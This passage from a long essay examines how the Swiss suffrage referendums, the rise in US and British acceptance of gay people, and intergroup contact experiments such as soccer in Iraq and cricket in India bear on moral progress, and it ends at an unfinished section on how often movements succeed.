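Legislators were often more willing than voters to give women the vote. They could hope that women would reward them at the next election, while an ordinary male voter gave up a little influence and got no such reward. But legislators could be just as resistant when they expected women to vote against them, as the French Senate was. Braun and Kvasnicka also find that, after accounting for other differences, American territories were no more likely than states to enfranchise women, even though a territorial legislature could do so without a referendum.

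Campaigners could change the result of a popular vote. Teele credits New York City's reversal to suffragists' precinct-by-precinct organizing. Swiss suffragists were generally more cautious, and Teele thinks this partly explains the delay there. In *Why Movements Succeed or Fail*, Banaszak (2001) compares the United States and Switzerland and attributes their different results to the movements' resources, lobbying and political allies.

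The Swiss referendums of 1959 and 1971 are unusually good evidence that men changed their minds about women's suffrage. In 1959 about 324,000 men voted yes and 655,000 voted no. In 1971 about 621,000 voted yes and 324,000 voted no. Support rose from 33 percent to 66 percent. If a quarter of the male electorate had been replaced between the votes, support would have reached only 58 percent, even if every man who left had been an opponent and every newcomer a supporter. Turnout was lower in 1971, and some opponents may have stayed at home, but that cannot explain why the number of yes votes almost doubled.

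Several things could have persuaded Swiss men. A few French-speaking cantons let women vote in local affairs soon after the 1959 defeat, and others followed, so men could see the results. This resembles what Anderson calls an experiment in living. By the late 1960s the government also wanted to join the European Convention on Human Rights, but with an exemption for its all-male franchise. Women's groups protested, and thousands of people marched on the capital in 1969. Campaigners could cite foreign expectations in their arguments, and they made it hard for the government to avoid another vote.

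Appenzell Innerrhoden held out longer. Its men made cantonal decisions at an open-air assembly, and in April 1990 they again refused to admit women. That November the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the canton's constitution must include women among its voters. The court had rejected a similar claim from women in the canton of Vaud in 1957, but by 1990 it could rely on an equality clause that Swiss men and women had voted to add to the federal constitution in 1981.

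## Why did attitudes to gay people change so quickly?

American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 2011, and kept rising for another decade. That was almost as fast as the change among Swiss men, whose support for women's suffrage doubled in twelve years. American surveys on homosexuality go back to the 1970s, so researchers can see when opinion changed and whose. They have no such polls of British opinion on slavery in the 1780s.

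### Fifty years of polls

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 whether sex between adults of the same sex is wrong. In *Coming Out in America*, Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019) count the answers "not wrong at all" and "sometimes wrong" as approval. By that measure, approval was about 20 percent in 1973 and still was at the end of the 1980s. It jumped between 1991 and 1993 and reached 59 percent in 2016.

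Gallup's questions start later but run up to May 2026:

| Year | Same-sex marriage should be legally valid | Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | not asked |
| 2004 | 42% | 42% |
| 2009 | 40% | 49% |
| 2011 (May) | 53% | 56% |
| 2015 (May) | 60% | 63% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

The early figures on support for same-sex marriage depend partly on what the interviewer had just asked. In 2004 support was 42 percent in a poll that began with other questions about gay rights, but 32 to 36 percent in polls that did not.

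Republicans account for most of the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), their support dropped from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026. Support fell six points to 67 percent among independents and stayed at 87 percent among Democrats. The overall fall of six points is not much bigger than the margin of error in a single poll, but support has fallen in three polls in a row.

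British opinion became less accepting before it reached a similar level. The share who told the British Social Attitudes survey that gay sex was "not wrong at all" fell from 17 percent in 1983 to 11 percent in 1987, when public alarm about AIDS was high, and then climbed to 67 percent by 2022. *A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 92 percent of Dutch people said society should accept homosexuality. The figure was 44 percent in South Korea and 14 percent in Russia.

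### New people or new opinions?

A country's average opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because tolerant young people replace less tolerant old ones. To distinguish this replacement from people changing their minds, researchers follow a cohort, meaning people born in the same years, from one survey to the next. If replacement explains all of the change, each cohort's average opinion should stay the same.

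Kumar and colleagues give Pew's figures on support for same-sex marriage by generation. Overall support rose from 35 percent in 2001 to 61 percent in 2019. The population shares below are rough estimates added for illustration.

| Generation | Share of adults in 2019 | Support in 2001 | Support in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation (born before 1946) | 10% | 21% | 45% |
| Baby Boomers (1946–64) | 28% | 32% | 51% |
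| Generation X (1965–80) | 25% | 49% | 58% |
| Millennials and younger | 37% | 51% | 74% |

If every generation had kept its 2001 opinion, the population of 2019 would have shown this much support:

0.10 × 21 + 0.28 × 32 + 0.25 × 49 + 0.37 × 51 ≈ 42 percent

Replacement would then explain 7 points of the 26-point rise. But in 2001 only the oldest Millennials were adults, and the rest formed their opinions later. If we count the youngest group's full 74 percent as replacement, the total comes to 51 percent and replacement explains 16 points. Either way, at least 10 points came from adults who changed their minds.

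This calculation assumes that growing older does not itself change people's views. Any two of age, year of birth and year of survey determine the third, so no statistical method can fully separate their effects without some assumption of this kind. If people tend to grow more conservative with age, even more of them must have changed their minds for other reasons.

Generational replacement cannot explain the jump in the early 1990s, because only a few percent of the adult population turns over in two years. Downey, in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, also sees a large period effect, a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time. This is unusual because most core social and political attitudes settle as people become adults and then stay fairly stable, as Rosenfeld explains in *Moving a Mountain*. An explanation therefore has to account for the change among people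 in their fifties as well as among their children.

### AIDS, activism and the election of 1992

Fernández and colleagues think the AIDS epidemic started the change in attitudes. By the end of 1992, about 93,000 Americans had died of the disease, many of them gay men. Because illness could expose a man's sexuality anyway, he had less to gain from hiding it, and the lack of a cure gave gay people an urgent reason to organize. In Newsweek polls, the share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from about 26 percent in the mid-1980s to 47 percent in 1994. Attendance at gay rights marches on Washington grew from an estimated 75,000 at the first march in 1979 to at least 200,000 in 1987 and at least 800,000 in 1993.

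Yet approval did not rise in the 1980s. Fernández and colleagues argue that attitudes changed only once gay rights became an issue in national politics. Gay voters were now organized and had money to give, so politicians had a reason to court them. In 1992 all five leading Democratic candidates for president backed ending the ban on gay people in the military, while the Republican platform defended it. The dispute continued after Bill Clinton won, and ended in "don't ask, don't tell," a compromise that let gay people serve if they kept their sexuality secret. In 1993 the three main evening news programs together ran a story about gay people every three or four days, compared with one about every 19 days over the previous decade.

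Everyone in the country could watch that debate, so Fernández and colleagues looked for places where it should have had more effect. They sorted 32 states by AIDS cases per 100,000 people up to the end of 1992. The average was 138 in the ten high-AIDS states, which included New York and California, and 30 in the thirteen low-AIDS states. They compared how much approval of gay relationships had risen in each group, using 21,727 survey answers from 1973 to 2002. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between the states.

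Approval in the low-AIDS states rose 10.9 points, from 15.7 percent in the 1970s to 26.6 percent in the period from 1992 to 2002. Fernández and colleagues estimate that it rose 5.5 points more in the high-AIDS states, after adjusting for age, sex, race, education, income and type of neighborhood. Since 5.5 is about half of 10.9, they conclude that the rise in the low-AIDS states would have been 50 percent larger if those states had had as much AIDS as the high-AIDS states.

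The result is less robust than that figure makes it look. It appears only after adjusting for people's characteristics, and only among women. Women's approval rose by 4 points in low-AIDS states, and the estimates imply it would have risen by about 12 if those states had had the AIDS rate of the high-AIDS states. Men's approval also rose, but no more in high-AIDS states than in low-AIDS ones. Women were somewhat more likely than men to have gay friends, which may partly explain the difference, but Fernández and colleagues could not establish the cause.

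They also tested three other explanations. Americans were becoming more tolerant of unpopular speech in general, but support for a gay person's right to speak or teach had grown steadily since the 1970s, with no comparable jump in 1992. High-AIDS states were already more liberal about sex, but the result for women held after controlling for earlier attitudes to premarital sex and pornography. Party politics was harder to rule out. Approval rose faster among Democrats than among Republicans in the 1990s, and controlling for party made the effect of AIDS a little smaller and less certain. A later paper, *Gay Politics Goes Mainstream* (Fernández and Parsa, 2021), dates the gap between the parties to the mid-1980s and finds that the debates of 1992–93 did not widen it. If so, people were not simply adopting their party's new position.

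Places with high AIDS rates also had more gay residents, more activism and more people coming out, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The published version of *Coming out in America* (2025) puts less weight on AIDS and attributes the start of the change to the debate over military service, which had more effect where people had more exposure to gay people.

Contest, elite competition and contact can each explain part of this result. Activism on its own did not persuade the public, since the movement grew enormously in the 1980s while approval stayed flat. But the Democrats would probably not have taken up the cause of a group that had not organized. Britain had no jump in 1991–93, which suggests that American politics set the timing in the United States. Yet British approval later rose at least as far, so the 1992 American election was not necessary for the change to happen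 in a similar country.

### Was it prosperity?

Both countries had grown rich. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up taking survival for granted care less about conformity and more about individual choice. In his account, poor and insecure societies enforce strict rules about sex because they need many children and close cooperation within families. Once people feel safe, those rules are no longer needed. Buchanan and Powell give a related evolutionary account, in which people are disposed to exclude outsiders when they face disease, scarcity or attack, but can develop a more inclusive morality where those threats are low.

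Economic growth has trouble explaining the timing. American income per person roughly doubled in the quarter-century after the Second World War. It grew by about another third between 1973 and 1991, while approval of gay relationships stayed at 20 percent. Approval then jumped just after a recession.

Inglehart thought security shapes people mainly while they are growing up, so decades can pass before a secure generation makes up most of the adult population. That explains a slow rise in acceptance as younger generations replace older ones, but many older Americans changed their minds too. Inglehart and two colleagues later proposed that change speeds up once the new values become dominant, because people who conformed to the old norm start conforming to the new one. This may help explain the rapid rise after 2009, when supporters were approaching a majority, but it cannot explain the change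 in 1992, when they were still a small minority.

Buchanan and Powell's account fits the 1980s better. Approval fell in Britain when AIDS appeared, and it also fell somewhat in the American states with high levels of AIDS. But American approval then jumped in 1992–93, when new AIDS cases peaked and, on their account, the threat of disease should have made people less tolerant.

Comparisons between people and between countries support the same conclusion. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 75 percent of Americans with household incomes above $100,000 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 64 percent of both those earning under $50,000 and those in between. That 11-point gap was much smaller than the 26-point gap between adults under 35 and those over 54, or the 50-point gap between the parties. In South Korea, a rich country, fewer than half of adults accepted homosexuality in 2019.

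Prosperity probably still helped indirectly. The historian John D'Emilio argued in 1983 that wage labor let people live outside the family household, which made it possible to build a life around same-sex relationships. Large gay communities then formed in American cities, and the movement of the 1980s came out of those communities. As with the British petitions against slavery, economic change may have mattered most because it helped people organize.

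### Why this prejudice fell faster than others

Racism and sexism declined too, but more slowly. Psychologists measure implicit bias with a timed sorting task, in which people pair a group with pleasant words faster if they associate it with good things. Kumar and colleagues report that implicit bias against gay people fell by 33 percent in about a decade, roughly twice as much as bias about race or gender did.

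They give two psychological explanations. The first is that gay people are born into families of every class, party, religion and race. A prejudiced white American can avoid knowing any Black people, because the two groups often live, study and work apart. A prejudiced straight person can't avoid gay people as easily, because he doesn't know in advance which of his children will be gay. The second is that gay people could hide their sexuality, though hiding it did them great harm. A man might therefore become close to a friend, or admire an actor, years before learning that the person was gay, which would have put him off at the start.

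People can care about one gay person without changing their opinion of others. Kumar and colleagues think many people reasoned that if their own gay daughter had done nothing wrong, neither had other gay people. People can resist this reasoning by treating the person they know as an exception. A father may decide, for example, that his daughter's relationship is about love but other gay people's relationships are not. This may be one reason why gay people with conventional lives have gained acceptance faster than those without.

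The comparison with women is a useful test of whether close relationships reduce prejudice, because men have always had close relationships with women and sexism survived. Kumar and colleagues reply that a boy knows from the beginning that his mother and sisters are female, so sexist expectations shape those relationships as they form. They contrast this with a straight person's friendship with someone who has not come out, which forms without the influence of prejudice against gay people.

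Their other explanation is the belief that gay people are "born this way." People seldom blame others for traits they did not choose and cannot change, and in experiments, stressing genetic causes increases support for gay rights. But similar beliefs about race and sex tend to make prejudice worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people use biology to excuse behavior when they think about gay people, but to justify inequality when they think about race and sex. They call this suggestion speculative, and the "born this way" explanation is the weaker of their two. People who have already become more tolerant may also find the biological explanation more attractive.

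Neither feature was new in 1990. Gay people had always been born into every kind of family, which can explain why opinion moved quickly once many of them came out, but not why they came out when they did. To explain the timing, Kumar and colleagues point to AIDS, urban gay communities, and the example of the civil rights and women's movements. Contest and contact therefore depended on each other in this case. Experiments can test whether contact changes minds or tolerant people simply have more gay friends.

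### Did courts and politicians lead or follow?

National leaders mostly followed public opinion. Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in May 2011. President Barack Obama endorsed it a year later, and the Supreme Court extended it to every state in June 2015, when support was already around 60 percent. Congress was slower still. *Gay Rights in Congress* compares votes by the same members on the same issues over time and finds that their positions rarely changed, even when their constituents' opinions had changed a good deal. Republicans tended to vote with their party even where most of their constituents favored gay rights.

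Some state courts did move ahead of public opinion. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex marriage in November 2003, when only about a third of Americans supported it. There may have been a brief backlash. In Gallup's polls, support fell from 39 percent in late June 2003, days after the Supreme Court had struck down the remaining laws against gay sex, to 31 percent in December. By the spring of 2005, support was back at 39 percent in a poll that asked the question in the same way.

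In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck used the 2015 ruling to study what a court can change. They first ran an experiment, before the decision, in which some participants read a made-up expert opinion that the Court would very probably rule for same-sex marriage, and others read that it very probably would not. Those who expected a favorable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

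Tankard and Paluck questioned the same 1,063 people five times between March and July 2015. Right after the real ruling, both liberals and conservatives raised their estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change.

Tankard told the Association for Psychological Science that a person's opinion is connected to their other views, such as religious ones, which make it harder to change. A guess about what other people think has no such support. For example, a churchgoer might oppose same-sex marriage because of the Bible and suppose that 40 percent of Americans support it. The ruling gives him no new reason to read the Bible differently, but it suggests that the country has moved further than he thought, so he might raise his guess to 55 percent. He may still vote against same-sex marriage but stop making jokes about gay people at work.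 Over several years, believing that most people accept something can also change a person's own opinion of it, though a five-month study would probably miss that.

People's estimates may have changed because of the street celebrations, wedding photographs and rainbow lights on the White House that followed the 2015 decision, rather than because of the Court's authority. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* describes a finding by Paluck's research group from May 2022, when someone leaked a draft of the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. After the leak, people's estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose. They seem to have taken their cue from the protests rather than the judges.

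Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found a larger effect of law. They used about a million answers to online bias tests over twelve years to compare states before and after they legalized same-sex marriage. Bias was already falling, but it fell faster after legalization. In the 15 states that had not legalized it by 2015, bias had been falling but began to rise after the Supreme Court's ruling. By 2019, co-author Eric Hehman, a psychologist, suspected that this rise had leveled off, according to Inverse. He also told McGill University (2019) that laws and attitudes may have influenced each other. The test-takers were volunteers, so a change in who volunteered could look like a change in bias.

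These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tankard and Paluck followed a national group for a few months, and opposite changes in different states could have canceled out. Other evidence on legalization is mixed. Fernández and colleagues cite one study in which American state laws left overall support unchanged but divided opinion more sharply, and another in which European partnership laws improved attitudes.

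### Backlash from the public or from leaders?

Before the 2015 ruling, commentators on both sides warned that the Court might provoke a lasting surge of hostility, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg shared the worry. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested this with online survey experiments in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* and found no such reaction, even among evangelical Christians. They argue in *Elite Mobilization* that apparent public backlash usually comes from leaders who already opposed gay rights and who organize supporters to stop further gains. Hostile laws and donations can then increase sharply even though opinion has hardly changed. *Grassroots America supports LBGTQ rights even when leaders do not* describes the same pattern from the purges of gay federal employees in the 1950s to the defeat of an antidiscrimination ordinance in Houston in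 2015.

Republican opinion has clearly changed since 2022, so mobilization is no longer the whole explanation. Acceptance fell seven years after the ruling, which makes a delayed reaction to it unlikely. Gallup notes that the fall coincided with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programs. The share of Republicans who found changing gender morally acceptable also fell, from 22 percent in 2021 to 5 percent in 2026. The polls are consistent with leaders having persuaded their followers, or with hostility over transgender issues having spread to gay people.

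Party leaders are a poor explanation for the possible rise in anti-gay bias among young people. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel found that anti-gay bias reached its low point in 2020, then rose about 10 percent in four years. According to The College Fix's *Anti-gay prejudice increasing among young people, Northwestern professors say*, the rise was larger among people under 25, and Charlesworth and Finkel blame social instability and distrust of the establishment after the pandemic. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, think polls show a milder change. Young women are very supportive, and young men hold about the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s. But the share of all Americans who said the country should do more for gay equality fell from 50 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025, perhaps because many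 thought gay people had already gained enough influence.

Adults under 35 remain the age group most supportive of same-sex marriage, with 78 percent in favor in 2026. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still stands.

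## Does knowing people from an excluded group change minds?

It is hard to tell whether having gay friends makes people tolerant or tolerant people have more gay friends, and research on every kind of prejudice has a similar problem. To get around it, economists and political scientists have run dozens of experiments in the past decade that randomly assign who meets whom.

### Allport's four conditions

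*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes early studies of American workplaces and housing that had begun to desegregate. White sailors in the merchant marine had better opinions of Black people the more voyages they had made with Black crewmates. Around 1950, two researchers interviewed white housewives in four public housing projects. Two projects in Newark put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, while two in New York assigned apartments without regard to race. The women in New York thought more highly of their Black neighbors and supported interracial housing more than those in Newark.

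In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport drew on this research to propose what psychologists now call the contact hypothesis. It holds that contact reduces prejudice under four conditions:

- The groups have equal status in the situation where they meet.
- They share a common goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Allport did not think that living side by side was enough. Of casual contact, he warned that "the more contact the more trouble."

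Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94 percent of the samples, people with more contact had less prejudice. The average correlation was about −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in contact therefore statistically explain only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice (0.21 squared). If contact and prejudice both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average contact have below-average prejudice, compared with 43 of every 100 people with below-average contact.

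Experimenters usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The correlation converts as follows:

2 × 0.21 / √(1 − 0.21²) ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

On an attitude scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, that is a difference of about 9 points.

Pettigrew and Tropp knew that tolerant people might seek out more contact. If that explained the correlation, it should be weaker where people had no choice about whom they met, but it was stronger, at −0.28 compared with −0.22 where they had full choice. This is a good reason to doubt that self-selection explains everything. However, the studies without choice were also generally better designed, and the difference disappeared after Pettigrew and Tropp allowed for study quality. They also ran several tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor striking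 results. Most were reassuring, but one left no significant relationship overall after adjusting for missing small studies.

### When chance decides who meets

Only 5 percent of those 515 studies were experiments, and many of the experimenters measured attitudes almost immediately. In one experiment, a gay man answered questions for 90 minutes in a college class on "deviant behavior," and the researchers tested the students within the hour, so the results cannot show whether anyone felt differently a week later.

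Paluck, Green and Green's *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2019) reviewed the 27 studies it found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Nearly all had positive results, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, but larger studies tended to find smaller effects. In the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance, the average was only 0.016. Without such a plan, a researcher who measures ten outcomes can emphasize the one that worked. Three studies are too few to settle the question, but many more have followed.

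| Year of review | Studies covered | Average effect, in standard deviations | Average in studies registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | No registered experiments |
| 2019 | 27 randomized studies with delayed measurement | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 2025 | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2026 | 61 papers on randomized, in-person contact | 0.29 | 0.15 |

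For his 2025 review, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, the economist Matt Lowe searched public registries for planned experiments and tracked down their results, including unpublished ones. The effect he found, 0.08 standard deviations, would raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 percent. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had a slightly larger effect of 0.13.

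Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) included unregistered experiments and found a much higher average than Lowe did, though it fell to 0.24 after a correction for publication bias. Even Clochard's average for registered studies is nearly twice Lowe's, probably in large part because Lowe counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. When Lowe applied this approach to 13 experiments that an earlier review by Clochard had also covered, their average fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Lowe's figure is therefore the safer guide to what a new program would achieve.

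Most of Lowe's experiments involved far less contact than a ten-year friendship. The median intervention lasted one hour, and half the interventions introduced people to only one member of the other group. But longer contact did not have noticeably larger effects. In Norway, some male recruits were randomly assigned to share a room with women during eight weeks of military boot camp. These men had more egalitarian views afterward, but the effect was gone six months later. Researchers in Hungary randomized school seating charts, which gave children several hundred hours of contact across ethnic lines, and found no clear effect on friendships or discrimination.

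In-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions reduced prejudice no more than the rest. But some experiments that varied one of the conditions found that it mattered. In Mexico, researchers paired supporters of rival parties for a ten-minute task and told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward a reward. Participants became more tolerant at first, but the change lasted only among those who had worked as equals.

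Surveys that follow the same people for months or years can cover more ordinary kinds of contact. Researchers usually test whether a person's contact in one survey predicts a change of attitude by the next. However, a person with an authoritarian outlook may avoid immigrants and dislike them in every survey, and researchers could mistake the dislike for an effect of the avoidance. Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis*, reanalyzed 31 datasets covering 33,348 people. Contact appeared to improve attitudes when they used the usual method, but not when they used two methods that better allow for lasting differences between people.

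The gaps between surveys might have been too long to catch the change. *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact* tests this with surveys a day, a week or a month apart. Less prejudiced people had more contact, but a person's prejudice did not rise and fall with the contact they had. These methods can still miss the effect of a friendship that changed someone's mind years before the first survey, because they would treat the result as a fixed difference between that person and others.

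### Soccer in Iraq and cricket in India

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, and about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) tested whether playing soccer together could repair some of the damage to relations between the two groups.

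Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, randomly assigning Muslims to some teams and fellow Christians to the others. The Muslims had also fled the Islamic State and were about as skilled as the added Christians. The leagues largely met Allport's conditions, since teammates had to cooperate to win, played by the same rules and had the backing of local Christian leaders.

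The table compares Christians who had Muslim teammates with Christians on all-Christian teams.

| What the player did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims at least weekly, six months later | 49 points more likely |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | 26 points more likely |
| Was willing to join a mixed team next season | 13 points more likely |
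| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Went to a dinner for Christians and Muslims | No detectable change |
| Gave $1 to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable change |

The players got along, and some of the goodwill extended to Muslims on other teams, but not clearly to Muslims outside the leagues. Christians with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. But they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups was arbitrary.

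The comparison is somewhat unfair, because voting for a fellow player involved no effort or risk, while going to the restaurant meant a 40-minute drive to a city many Christians had reason to fear. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did behave better toward Muslim strangers, but Mousa had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result is only a lead for further research.

*Types of Contact* (Lowe 2021) had found something similar in India. Lowe randomly assigned young men to cricket leagues or to a control group. Some players joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed teams. Lowe also assigned opponents at random, so he could compare meeting men of other castes as teammates with meeting them as rivals.

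Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded more efficiently with other castes and favored their own caste less. Men whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50 percent more players from other castes when picking a team for a future match. Playing against other castes seemed to have the opposite effect, though Lowe could not estimate it precisely. Lowe paid some teams for their joint performance and others for individual performance. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete with one another, but mixed teams did about equally well under both schemes, so a shared goal seems to have mattered more than perfect cooperation.

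Some of the friendships and trades involved men who had not been teammates, but these effects were weaker and limited to the village. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* summarizes a later Indian experiment by Lowe and three colleagues, which compared meeting many people from another group with getting to know one person well. Meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, and knowing one person built social and economic ties, but neither fully changed how participants treated the wider group.

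This limitation matters greatly for moral progress because laws mostly affect strangers. A Christian who trains every week with two Muslim friends may still vote for a party that wants to keep Muslims out of his town. Across the experiments where Lowe could make the comparison, contact had a clearly larger effect on outcomes that included the people met than on those that concerned their group as a whole.

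### Gay friends and doorstep conversations

Only three of Clochard's 61 papers concern prejudice against gay or transgender people, so much of the evidence must come from elsewhere. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta (2018) used General Social Survey interviews with the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. People who had a gay acquaintance in 2006 became more accepting of homosexuality afterward than people who did not. This was true even of people who started with negative views and were otherwise unlikely to know anyone gay.

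DellaPosta called this a conservative test. It makes simple self-selection less likely, but it cannot rule out every confounder. For example, someone who works in a large, mixed office might be more likely both to know a gay colleague in 2006 and to hear arguments for gay rights over the next four years.

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published what looked like experimental proof that contact changes minds. Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that one doorstep conversation could increase a voter's support for same-sex marriage. Gay and straight canvassers both seemed to persuade people at first, but only the gay canvassers' effect was still there nine months later, as the contact hypothesis would predict.

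Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, wanted to run a similar study and noticed that the data looked wrong. The survey company that had supposedly collected the answers told them it knew nothing about the project. Green, who had relied on LaCour for the data, asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so in May 2015.

Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami, with 501 voters. Canvassers talked with some of them for about ten minutes about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Other voters talked with canvassers about recycling. Voters in the first group felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect lasted at least three months. They also showed more support for a law against discrimination, even after seeing arguments against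 the law.

In Miami, canvassers who were not transgender were also effective, so the result does not support the retracted paper's main claim. The effect seems to have come from conversations in which voters connected someone else's experience to their own, and meeting a transgender person was apparently not essential.

In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments with smaller effects. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, canvassers who only made arguments had no effect, but those who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two, about transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04. On the 100-point scale used earlier, 0.08 standard deviations would be less than 2 points.

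These experiments are evidence about contest from below as much as about contact, because the Miami canvassers worked with gay and transgender rights groups and door-to-door canvassing is an ordinary campaign tactic. The findings suggest that organized dissent can persuade people without frightening them, though it works slowly and requires more than argument.

### Can friendship weaken protest?

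Contact might help an excluded group by making others like its members, but it might also hurt the group by making them less angry. Shum et al. (2025) describe evidence that direct contact with an advantaged group can make disadvantaged people less likely to join collective action, such as protests.

In a 2009 study, the psychologist Tamar Saguy and colleagues divided students into two groups and let one of them decide how to share out extra course credits. First, the groups talked either about what they had in common or about their differences. Students in the weaker group expected fairer treatment after talking about what they had in common, but the stronger group favored itself just as much as it did after talking about differences. In a second study, Arab citizens of Israel who had more Jewish friends were more likely to see Jews as fair and less likely to support changes that would make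 the two groups more equal.

The laboratory groups had only just formed, and the Israeli study was a survey, so neither shows that friendship has ever weakened a real movement. Tabea Hässler and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern among 12,997 people in 69 countries. Ethnic minorities and gay and transgender people who had more contact with the majority tended to support social change less, while ethnic majorities and straight people who had more contact with these groups tended to support it more.

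The second finding is a partial reply, since a movement that loses a little anger may gain allies with votes and money. Hässler and colleagues also found that the result depended heavily on what they measured. Contact went with greater willingness among both minority and majority members to work together for equality. They measured everything at one time, so minority members who were already content may have made more majority friends, rather than becoming content through contact.

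In experiments by Julia Becker and colleagues (2013), friendly contact with an advantaged person reduced disadvantaged people's interest in public protest unless that person openly called the inequality unjust. If that holds outside the laboratory, friendships reduce interest in protest mainly when nobody mentions the injustice.

Contact does not seem to have weakened the American gay rights movement, since its marches grew in the same years that many more straight people came to know someone gay. But AIDS was also driving people to protest, which could have hidden a calming effect of contact.

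### Daily contact without equality

Contact alone does not end prejudice, or slaveholders would have been among the first abolitionists. In the American South, enslaved women cooked for white families and nursed their children, and some owners claimed to love the people they owned. Most Britons who signed petitions against slavery had probably never met a slave. A few early critics had seen slavery up close, including the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who had lived in Barbados, but far more people saw it every day and defended it. Sexism is even harder to square with the idea that contact ends prejudice, since it survived centuries of men living with their wives.

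Neither case would have surprised Allport. Masters and slaves did not meet as equals, and law and custom supported the master's authority. A husband and wife shared many goals and cooperated every day, but the law put the husband in charge. The experiment in Mexico suggests that equal status matters, since contact there had a lasting effect only when both partners counted equally.

If contact works best between equals, something else has to create settings in which people meet as equals. This is a difficulty for the view that contact was the main driver of moral progress. The whole society doesn't have to become equal first. A cricket team can put men of different castes on the same footing for an afternoon, but somebody has to organize the team. The sailors and housewives in the early American studies met because officials had stopped separating them by race, after years of pressure from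 Black organizations.

Gay people could sometimes meet this condition without such help. A man who came out to his brother at thirty had already been his equal for decades. None of the experiments reproduces this, because they introduce strangers, whereas coming out reveals something new about a person one already knows. The small average effects in Lowe's review may therefore understate how much coming out changed minds.

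Coming out was also a deliberate strategy. After the Stonewall riots of 1969, in which patrons of a New York gay bar fought back against a police raid, gay activists urged other gay people to stop hiding. In 1978 Californians voted on a proposal to let public schools fire gay teachers. Harvey Milk, an openly gay member of San Francisco's governing board, told gay people to come out to their relatives, friends and coworkers so that voters would know whom the law would hurt. The proposal lost by 58 percent to 42. Ronald Reagan, a former governor, had also opposed it, so we cannot tell from the result how many votes Milk's strategy won.

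Ten years later, activists founded National Coming Out Day on the first anniversary of the 1987 march on Washington. Much of the contact that changed straight people's minds thus happened because a movement asked its members to come out, and they did so at the risk of losing their jobs and families. The movement wasn't responsible for all of it, since AIDS also exposed many men who had never chosen to come out.

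## Do movements usually succeed, and do they favor better causes?

Abolition, the wider franchise and gay rights are famous partly because they succeeded, and people call them progress because they approve of the results. Cases chosen this way can show how contest has worked, but not how often it works or whether it helps good causes more than bad ones.

To avoid a selection problem, researchers have to count failed movements and include movements they dislike. Suppose a country has had 200 movements, 100 that would have improved it and 100 that would have made it worse, and ten of each kind succeeded. A historian who studies only the ten successes she admires may find contest from below behind every one of them. She would miss that nine in ten movements failed and that good causes did no better than bad ones.

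### How often campaigns win

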